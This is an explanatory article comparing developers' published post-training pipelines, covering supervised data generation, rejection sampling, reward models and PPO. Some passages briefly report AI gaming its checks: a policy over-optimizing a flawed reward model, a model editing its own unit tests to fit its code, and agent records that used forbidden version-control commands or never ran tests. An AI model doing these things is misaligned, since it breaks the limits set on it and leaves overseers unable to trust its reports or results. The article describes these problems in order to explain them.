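# How similar are AI developers' post-training pipelines? What model technical reports disclose

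## What post-training is and which reports are compared

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining. It ranges from imitating example answers to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is updated using their scores. Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions, uses software tools and declines some requests. Several companies that let anyone download their models also publish technical reports on how they trained them. The reports compared here cover Meta's Llama, Google DeepMind's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, NVIDIA's Nemotron and DeepSeek's own models. They date from July 2023 to October 2026, a period long enough to see whether separate developers have settled on the same approach to post-training.

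### What pretraining leaves undone

In pretraining, developers train a network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each token from the ones before it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective weights every token equally, whatever its quality. The resulting base model therefore cannot distinguish answers people would prefer from those they would not.

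The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the effect of post-training with one prompt: "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completed the sentence with George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, but only the post-trained one responded to the prompt as a question.

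Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds beyond a style of response. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format, so a small set of examples should be enough. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, rejects this hypothesis. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. The Allen Institute raised the benchmark average of OLMoE Instruct, a small model, from 35 to 48 mainly by redoing its post-training. That gain shows that post-training matters a great deal to scores, but not whether the ability was already latent in the base model. Lambert thinks much of it was, and expects that view to fit light post-training better than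 the compute-heavy post-training now common for frontier models.

### InstructGPT's three stages

Later pipelines build on the one OpenAI published in March 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained GPT-3 further in three stages.

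The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to reproduce example answers written by a team of about 40 contractors. The roughly 13,000 prompts came partly from customers of OpenAI's programming interface and partly from the contractors, who had to write the earliest ones because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The training objective was still next-token prediction, but now only on these answers. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes over the data. The model was overfitting after the first pass by the usual test, prediction error on held-out examples, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving.

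In the second stage, the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. They ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the model it scored had 175 billion, because training could be unstable for reward models of the larger size.

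The reward model learns by minimizing this loss, averaged over the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{chosen}}$ is the score of the answer that the labeler preferred and $r_{\text{rejected}}$ is the score of the other. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the sigmoid of the gap between the two scores is the probability that a person picks the chosen answer. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer is two points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that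 the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

In the third stage the model answered about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, and reinforcement learning pushed it toward answers that the reward model scored highly. In this setting researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule for producing answers to prompts. The core of the objective, which most later work on preferences inherits in some form, is reward minus a penalty for drifting:

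$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

In this expression, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled answers. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the parameters being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, which for InstructGPT is the supervised fine-tuned model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities are from the reference's. It is the average of $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. If an answer is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference,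 the logarithm is 0.69, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 lowers that answer's score by about 0.07.

The penalty is meant to limit over-optimization, in which a policy optimized hard against the reward model finds answers that score well but that people would dislike. This can happen because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues also found that their policy got worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising $\beta$ did not fully fix this and considerably lowered the reward. Mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning worked better, though some of the decline remained.

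OpenAI optimized the objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy samples an answer, and the reward model scores it. A second trained network, the value model, estimates the expected reward from each point in the answer. PPO makes tokens more likely when the outcome is better than the estimate and less likely when it is worse. Several updates reuse the same batch of answers, so PPO also tracks the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. It limits the benefit an update can get from moving that ratio away from 1. With the limit at 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than a fifth brings no further benefit.

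PPO uses a lot of memory because it holds four models at once, which Wang and colleagues list as the policy, reference, reward and value models. Two later algorithms need fewer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each answer against others to the same prompt, so it needs no value model.

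InstructGPT's results explain why others adopted its design. Labelers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer had to stay within a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The supervised and reinforcement learning runs for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

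These judgments came from a small group of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model's appeal extended beyond the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues still describe it as aligned to a specific group's preferences and don't claim that it is aligned to "human values" in general.

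### The reports

Post-training pipelines became longer and more varied after 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single pass to repeated rounds in Llama 2 and Llama 3, then to large-scale reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1, and in 2026 to pipelines that train many specialist models and merge them into one.

Most of the evidence for this comparison comes from technical reports, but the kind of document varies. NVIDIA introduced its Nemotron 3 family with an overview, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), and a report on the smallest model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) cover larger and newer models. The latest reports from DeepSeek and Google DeepMind are *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), respectively.

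Alibaba has started to publish less about its main models. It published full reports for Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but for the main Qwen3.5 models, the release log kept by Qwen, the company's model team, points to a blog post and model cards (short data sheets). *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a multimodal variant. When Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max in August, it had issued neither a technical report nor a model card, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on the launch that lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

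| Date | Model | Developer | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Technical report |
| March 2024 | Gemma 1 | Google DeepMind | Technical report |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | Technical report |
| July 2024 | Qwen2 | Alibaba | Technical report |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta | Technical report |
| August 2024 | Gemma 2 | Google DeepMind | Technical report |
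| December 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | Technical report |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Technical report |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Technical report, later a journal article |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 | Google DeepMind | Technical report |
| May 2025 | Llama-Nemotron | NVIDIA | Technical report |
| May 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | Technical report |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Technical report |
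| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 family | NVIDIA | Overview paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* |
| December 2025 | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | NVIDIA | Technical report |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Blog post and model cards |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni | Alibaba | Technical report by Han and colleagues |
| April 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek | Technical report (preprint June 2026) |
| June 2026 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVIDIA | Technical report |
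| July 2026 | Gemma 4 | Google DeepMind | Technical report by El Abd and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Company announcement |
| October 2026 | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | NVIDIA | Technical report |

### Four senses of convergence

Pipelines can become more similar in their components, the order of those components, their data, or their target behaviour. Similarity in one of these does not imply similarity in the others.

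Components are the individual training methods. Lambert writes that modern models trained with human feedback always go through supervised fine-tuning and then some mixture of other methods. Agreement on components is the easiest kind to find and the least informative, since developers can build very different pipelines from the same few methods.

Comparing the order of training steps is a stricter test of similarity than comparing which methods were used. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 both use rejection sampling, drawing several answers per prompt and training on the best or the correct ones. In the outline by Lambert and Timbers, Meta placed it before PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in Llama 2's training rounds. DeepSeek placed it after a long run of reinforcement learning, to turn answers from that run into new supervised examples, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

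Developers who use the same few models to generate training examples may end up with similar data even if their pipelines differ. InstructGPT's examples came from its contractors, whereas most of Tülu 3's roughly one million examples were synthetic and came from models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Conversely, developers sometimes run the same stages on different prompts and so train different skills.

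The intended behaviour is the hardest thing to infer from a pipeline, because the preference loss doesn't include a labeler's reasons for preferring an answer. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness when it collected InstructGPT's training data, even for requests that might do harm, and told labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. A developer could reverse that priority for the training data, keep every formula above, and get a model that refuses far more often.

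### What kind of evidence a technical report is

A technical report is a developer's account of its own product, and the developer chooses what to include. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their conceptual claims mainly on archival papers and use developers' reports more selectively, to illustrate emerging practice. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, and that published results in this area are often noisy and hard to reproduce in other settings. Even Ouyang and colleagues, who documented InstructGPT well, do not say whether they reused prompts from one stage in another.

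Reports are therefore better evidence that a developer used a method than that it did not. Lambert and Timbers found "no mention" of one recent distillation technique in the report on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, which is as far as such a reading can go. (What the developers leave out, and how often, is a subject of its own.)

Outsiders can check some of what developers report. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra with a collection of post-training datasets and the reward model it had used for learning from human feedback. This is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgments. DeepSeek's account of R1 later appeared in the journal *Nature*. But repeating a training run costs much more than inspecting a dataset. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a mid-sized model from the Allen Institute, used 200 graphics processors for four weeks, according to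 Lambert, and a single experiment on how such training scales can use 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. Few groups outside the large developers can afford to rerun a pipeline with one stage removed, so most claims about what a stage contributes rest on the developer's measurements alone.

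## How the supervised training examples are made

Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts paired with answers good enough to imitate. OpenAI paid contractors to write the answers for InstructGPT. The developers compared here now use language models to write all but a small share of the answers, though people still supply some prompts, compare answers and check samples.

### Llama 2 and the end of large-scale human writing

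Meta started fine-tuning Llama 2 on public instruction datasets. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that many of these were too low in quality and diversity, especially for teaching dialogue. Results improved notably when Meta set aside millions of third-party examples and used a far smaller number written by paid vendors. Meta stopped collecting these after 27,540 annotations. Data from different vendors produced markedly different models, so the vendors' work also needed checking.

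Meta's researchers compared the annotators' answers with answers sampled from the fine-tuned model, checking 180 examples by hand. They were surprised to find that the samples were often competitive with the human writing. Meta therefore shifted its annotation effort to preference comparisons and collected about 1.4 million of them. The evidence for this shift is thin, because the sample was small and "often competitive" is an impression rather than a measured rate. But other developers made the same shift, and most took it further.

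Meta also used Llama 2's chat model to generate examples that trained it to follow an instruction throughout a conversation. Early versions stopped following instructions, such as to act as a public figure, after a few turns. The researchers attached the instruction to every user message in a dialogue and sampled answers from the latest model. They then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and trained on the result, ignoring the loss on earlier turns. The retrained model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

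### Rejection sampling

If a model sometimes writes an answer as good as an annotator's, it can supply its own training examples, provided that the developer can tell which answers are good. Rejection sampling is the standard procedure:

1. Collect a set of prompts.
2. Sample K answers to each prompt from a current version of the model. The temperature, a setting for how random the choice of each token is, must be high enough for the answers to differ.
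3. Score every answer with a reward model, a program or another language model.
4. Select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, or every answer that passes a test.
5. Fine-tune on the selected answers as if people had written them.

With a reward model $r$, the selected answer to a prompt $x$ is

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \le K}\; r(x, y_i)$$

and the training loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, the usual loss of supervised fine-tuning. The rejected answers play no further part. Touvron and colleagues contrast this with PPO, which draws one answer per prompt but takes each new answer from a model that the previous update has already changed. In rejection sampling, all the answers in a round come from the model as it stood at the start. Repeating the rounds makes the two methods more alike.

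Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model with human feedback. It used only rejection sampling until the fourth version, and then ran PPO after rejection sampling. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced samples, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on them too. Meta left the effect of training smaller models on a larger model's answers for later study.

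Repeated rounds can weaken a skill when few of the selected answers use it. The third version, which Meta trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming verse. In later rounds the researchers added the best samples from all previous versions. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures.

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of post-training and typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The answers came from the best checkpoint of the previous round or from one that was strongest at a particular skill. A reward model again picked the best answer. In later rounds, Meta added instructions about tone and format to the prompts used for sampling. Meta did not use rejection sampling for its tool-use data because it saw no gain on its tool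 benchmarks. Instead, annotators chose between individual messages or edited them.

DeepSeek selected answers by correctness when it built R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes sampling several answers to each reasoning prompt from a checkpoint that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and keeping only the correct ones. A prompt could therefore contribute several examples or none, whereas picking the highest-scoring answer always yields one example per prompt, even if that answer is poor.

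The procedure is still in use. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, reports sampling four responses per question and using a language model to check that the reasoning is coherent, avoids repetition and is based on the image. NVIDIA applied a stricter test to examples of code in CUDA, its language for programming graphics processors. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the company discarded programs that failed to compile or gave wrong numerical results, and kept the fastest of the rest.

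| Pipeline | Source of the samples | Samples per prompt | Scorer | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Latest 70B chat model | K (tests ran up to 100) | Reward model | Highest score |
| Llama 3 | Best recent checkpoint, overall or for one skill | Usually 10 to 30 | Reward model | Highest score |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Checkpoint from the first reinforcement learning stage | Several | Answer check, or DeepSeek-V3 as judge | All correct, readable answers |
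| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Model after its first reinforcement learning stage | 4 | Includes a language-model critic | Rejects weak reasoning |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, CUDA examples | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | Several | Compiler, numerical tests, timing | Fastest correct program |

The number of samples matters because a good answer has to be present before anything can select it. If a share $p$ of the model's answers to a prompt are good and the samples are independent, the chance of finding at least one good answer is

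$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

When 10% of answers are good, the chance of getting at least one good answer is 34% with 4 samples, 65% with 10, and 96% with 30. Harder prompts need far more samples. If 1% of answers are good, the chance with 30 samples is only 26%.

An average can also be misleading. Suppose that 20% of answers are good on half of the prompts and none are good on the other half. The average is still 10%, but drawing 30 samples per prompt now yields a good answer for only about half of the prompts, and drawing more will not help. Touvron and colleagues plotted this curve for a real model, using reward scores. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 100, the maximum score kept rising while the median stayed flat. They interpreted the gap between the two as the potential gain from training on the best answer.

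### How a flawed scorer spoils the gain

These percentages are upper limits, since a good answer among the samples is useful only if the scorer picks it. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 agreed with annotators on 81% of the helpfulness pairs in which one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% of those in which the difference was negligible, where chance would give 50%.

Suppose a scorer ranks a good answer above a bad one 80% of the time, and its scores for good and bad answers follow two bell curves of equal width. If 10% of samples are good, the top-scoring answer out of 10 is good about 33% of the time, while a perfect scorer would find a good one 65% of the time. With 30 samples, those figures rise to just under half and 96%. A random pick would be good 10% of the time, so selection still helps, but more than half of the possible gain is lost because each extra bad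 sample is another chance for a bad answer to outscore the good ones.

Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives the example of a scorer that may favour long, unhelpful answers because they are long. Drawing more samples from the model then turns up longer answers, and training on them teaches the model to write at length. Touvron and colleagues guarded against this kind of over-optimization by tracking scores from a second, more general reward model trained on a variety of public datasets. They had seen no divergence from human preferences, and suggested that repeated model updates might be preventing it.

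Pass-or-fail checks have a different weakness. They can work well on easy prompts but let through mostly wrong answers on hard ones. If a check passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and 10 out of 100 samples are good, it passes nine good answers and nine bad ones, so half of the resulting training examples are wrong. Drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion. On a prompt where only 1% of answers are good, about 92% of those that pass the same check are wrong.

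Even an exact check of the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten blind guesses include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. In Llama 3's mathematics data, Meta tried to catch correct answers reached through unsound reasoning by using additional reward models to evaluate individual steps and by prompting Llama 3 itself to judge whether a solution was valid. Where a solution mixed text with Python, Meta also ran the code.

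For programming problems, the quality of the check depends on the tests. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two competition sites that don't publish their test cases. It had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. The researchers then filtered the tests using human competitors' past submissions. They removed any test that known correct submissions failed, then chose tests that exposed known incorrect ones.

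### Llama 3's mix and its code data

Meta built Llama 3's supervised set from three sources: prompts from its annotators with rejection-sampled answers, synthetic data aimed at particular skills, and small amounts of human-curated data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* breaks down the part of the set meant to make the model helpful:

| Category | Share of examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
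| General English | 52.66% | 974 |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 662 |
| Code | 14.89% | 753 |
| Exam-like | 8.14% | 298 |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 521 |
| Long context | 0.11% | 38,136 |

The long-context row covers few examples but about 5% of the tokens, so shares of examples can be misleading. Meta added these examples after finding that fine-tuning on short ones alone made the model much worse at handling long documents. Few people would read tens of thousands of tokens to write one answer, so an earlier version of Llama 3 wrote most of the examples. Meta gave it an 8,000-token piece of a document and asked it to write a question and answer. Meta then trained the new model on that question and answer, together with the whole document.

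Meta describes its code data most fully. It trained a code specialist by copying the model partway through pretraining and training the copy on a trillion more tokens, over 85% of them code. Meta used this specialist to help collect annotations and to produce samples for coding prompts. It also used the specialist and Llama 3 to generate more than 2.7 million synthetic code examples.

Meta found early on that its models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters improved a lot when trained on a larger model's answers. It had no larger model to produce answers for the 405-billion-parameter model, and training that model on its own output did not help and sometimes made it worse. This result shaped how Meta made its supervised training examples. Unfiltered samples only repeat what the model already tends to write, whereas rejection sampling adds information from the scorer. For code, Meta could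 get that information by running the program.

About a million of the examples came from the following loop:

1. The model reads a random snippet of real code and writes a programming problem inspired by it.
2. It writes a solution in a given language, with comments that explain its reasoning. Meta includes general rules of good programming in the prompt.
3. A parser and a linter, programs that inspect code without running it, look for syntax errors, uninitialized variables and similar faults.
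4. The model writes unit tests, which Meta runs together with the solution in an isolated environment.
5. If anything fails, the model receives the problem, the faulty code and the error output, and tries again.
6. Meta keeps only the dialogues that end by passing every check.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected, so the set contains examples of repairing code as well as writing it. The fourth step is the weak point because the same model writes both the solution and the tests, and after a failure it may change the tests to fit the code. Meta therefore describes the procedure as only an approximation of correctness.

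Two other methods supplied the rest. In the first, Llama 3 translated programs from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP, and Meta checked the results by compiling and running them. This significantly improved scores in the less common languages. The second method, backtranslation, produced about 1.2 million dialogues on tasks such as explaining and documenting code, where running a program is a poor test of quality. Llama 3 explained a piece of real code, rebuilt it from the explanation alone, and compared the rebuilt version with the original. Meta kept the examples with the highest scores. The idea is that Llama 3 can rarely rebuild the same program from a poor explanation.

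For languages other than English, Meta relied more on existing material. Only 2.4% of the multilingual examples were human annotations, while 44.2% came from older language-processing datasets, 34.6% were translated reasoning problems and 18.8% came from rejection sampling. Meta otherwise avoided machine translation, which can sound unnatural and carry over cultural bias, but mathematics problems use simple language and translated well.

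### Filtering

Model-written data has recurring faults. Early rounds of Llama 3's data contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, which Meta reduced with simple rules. It then used models to sort what remained in several ways:

- A small Llama 3 model labelled each example by topic, from broad ones such as mathematical reasoning to narrow ones such as trigonometry.
- For quality, Meta accepted an example if the reward model placed it in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gave it the highest possible rating. The two measures often disagreed, and combining them found more of the good examples in Meta's internal tests.
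- For difficulty, Llama 3 70B tagged the separate intentions in each prompt, on the theory that more intentions make a harder task. Llama 3 also rated each dialogue's difficulty on a three-point scale.
- To remove near-duplicates, Meta clustered dialogues by meaning and ranked each cluster by quality score multiplied by difficulty score. It went down the ranking and kept an example only if it was different enough from those already kept in that cluster.

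Alibaba used the opposite rule, keeping only the answers that every scorer found flawless. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes the scorers as a critic model and a system of several cooperating model judges. Two developers can therefore both report filtering with several model judges, even if one accepts an example on a single vote and the other requires unanimity.

Filtering too strictly can lower a model's performance, as Meta found with Llama 3. Meta had earlier versions of the model give coding answers one point for correctness and one for style, and at first kept only answers that earned both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts, whose answers are more likely to contain a flaw. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. A unanimity rule like Alibaba's also risks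 removing too many hard prompts unless another step protects them.

### Which model writes the examples

If a strong model gains nothing from training on its own raw output, a developer needs to either filter that output well or generate the examples with a better model. For Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA switched to a stronger generating model as soon as it had one. The company used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for training the reward model and preference tuning. Its pipeline synthesized more than 98% of the data for supervised and preference training.

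NVIDIA automated the prompts as well. It used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral, to turn 3,000 topics into questions and writing tasks, and about 29,000 keywords into Python and mathematics problems. A model then wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages for three turns. The researchers gave the simulated user a personality and removed polite phrases from its messages, which they considered unlike real questions. The reward model scored each dialogue, and NVIDIA dropped those below a threshold. Mixtral's answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness than its answers to real users' prompts, which suggests that the synthetic prompts were easier. NVIDIA also mixed in real prompts from a public collection of chat logs.

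Mixtral also generated the first set of answers. NVIDIA used them to train an early checkpoint of its own model, which outperformed Mixtral and generated the next set. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* concludes that the teacher model's quality does not limit the student's. But pretraining continued in parallel, so each student also started from a better base model, and NVIDIA credits the improvement to both the better answers and the better base model.

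The order of the supervised examples also affected performance. NVIDIA found that coding skills conflicted with others when it trained on everything at once, so it trained first on about 800,000 code examples and then on 200,000 general ones. The first stage raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 57.3 to 70.7. The second raised the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point rating of conversation, from 6.79 to 7.99, but the HumanEval score fell to 66.5, even though NVIDIA reused 2% of the first stage's code examples to limit forgetting.

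Over the same period, Alibaba's set grew from more than 500,000 examples for Qwen2 (*Qwen2 Technical Report*, 2024) to more than a million for Qwen2.5. The number of passes, sequence length and learning-rate range stayed the same, so almost all of the reported change in this stage was in the data. For instruction-following examples, a model wrote an instruction along with code to check whether an answer obeyed it, and Alibaba kept only answers that passed. For long-answer examples, Alibaba used long texts from the pretraining data as the answers and had a model write a matching request for each one.

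DeepSeek trained models specifically to write some of the 1.5 million examples described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It started from an internal version of R1, whose answers were accurate but long, badly formatted and overthought. For each domain, such as mathematics or code, it trained a specialist model on two kinds of example: problems paired with their original, concise answers, and the same problems paired with R1's answers and an instruction to reflect and verify. After hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, the specialist combined both styles without the instruction. DeepSeek then used rejection sampling to select the final examples from the specialists' answers. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

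DeepSeek measured the effect of this reasoning data by training the older DeepSeek-V2.5 to imitate a reasoning model's answers. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.6 to 83.2, but the average answer length nearly doubled, from 769 to 1,510 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the score rose from 31.1 to 37.4, and answers were only 9% longer.

### R1's two supervised sets

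DeepSeek used supervised examples twice in training R1 itself. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, but its answers mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned R1 on a small "cold-start" set before reinforcement learning. To make this set, it sampled several R1-Zero answers to each of thousands of prompts and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest in the same style, using their rewrites as examples, and people checked the results again.

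DeepSeek says that its motive was mainly the user's experience. The cold-start reasoning uses "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek cautions that it engineered this vivid style, which may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Lambert puts the set at more than 100,000 samples, while DeepSeek, the first-hand source, reports thousands.

DeepSeek made the second set after the first stage of reinforcement learning. This set is far larger, at 804,745 examples. About 600,000 are reasoning examples from rejection sampling. Where no rule could check an answer, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge it against the reference answer. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and some come from DeepSeek-V3's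 own supervised set. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to help write V3's examples, and used V3 to rewrite, judge and contribute examples for R1.

General examples make up 22% of this set but about 6% of its tokens, because mathematics and code answers average more than 6,000 tokens, while general answers average about 1,400. Nearly all the conversations have a single turn, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1 in longer conversations.

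### Learning from other developers' models

*DeepSeek-V4* describes DeepSeek's latest pipeline, in which each specialist model's training starts with supervised fine-tuning on domain-specific data, a step previously used to prepare one general model. The specialists then go through reinforcement learning before a final merger.

NVIDIA has kept a broad supervised stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra and generated much of the data for it with other companies' open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant of it generated 3.7 million mathematics examples. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B generated 3.5 million reasoning traces for competitive programming, which NVIDIA filtered by rejection sampling. For chat, NVIDIA sampled several answers from GLM-5 and used its own generative reward model to select among them. NVIDIA sometimes left weaker answers in the earlier turns of a conversation and trained only on the final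 answer, so that the model would learn to recover from a poor start.

Examples of agents at work need to be filtered for how the agent did the task as well as whether it succeeded. Many of the records NVIDIA collected of models fixing software bugs showed the model completing the task in ways NVIDIA did not want to teach. It excluded records in which the model used forbidden version-control commands, went back and forth between edits and tests, left debugging statements behind or never ran a test. NVIDIA also dropped research records from a public dataset when it could not clear their sources for commercial use, which left about 21,700 of more than 97,000.

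| Model | Supervised examples reported | Main source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 27,540 annotations, before rejection sampling | Vendors' annotators |
| Nemotron-4 340B | About 1 million | Mixtral, then NVIDIA's own intermediate models |
| Llama 3 | 2.7 million synthetic code examples, plus other data | Earlier Llama 3 versions and specialists |
| Qwen2.5 | More than 1 million | Models, with some existing long texts |
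| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.5 million | Internal specialists and DeepSeek-V2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 804,745 in the larger set | R1's own checkpoint and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than 8 million in the sets with stated sizes | Largely other developers' open-weight models |

These counts are not strictly comparable, because one example may be a short reply and another a record of dozens of actions. Any resemblance between Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek's models may exist partly because DeepSeek's models generated millions of the examples NVIDIA used.

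## Reward models trained on preference comparisons

The reward models that score answers for rejection sampling and PPO differ between developers in how many there are, what each one scores, and whose judgments it learns from. Meta documented Llama 2's reward models in the most detail, and many later designs simplify or change parts of them.

### Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers. These came from two versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures to make the answers more varied. Annotators also rated how strong their preference was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Touvron and colleagues chose this two-way comparison over other schemes mainly because it let them collect a wider range of prompts.

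Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines. In the safety task, they focused on adversarial prompts, which try to draw out a harmful answer, and also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, the preferred answer was safe and the other was unsafe; in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta excluded every comparison in which annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer answer.

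Meta collected the 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. It kept collecting them because each new version of the chat model wrote different answers, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. As the chat model improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share of "negligibly better/unsure" ratings rose. Meta had started with about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, and it kept using them because they did no visible harm.

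### Why Meta trained two reward models

An answer can be both helpful and unsafe. Meta's helpfulness reward model gave 0.98 out of 1 to a model's clear explanation of how masterminds set up a Ponzi scheme, while its safety reward model gave the same answer 0.21. A refusal to explain how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

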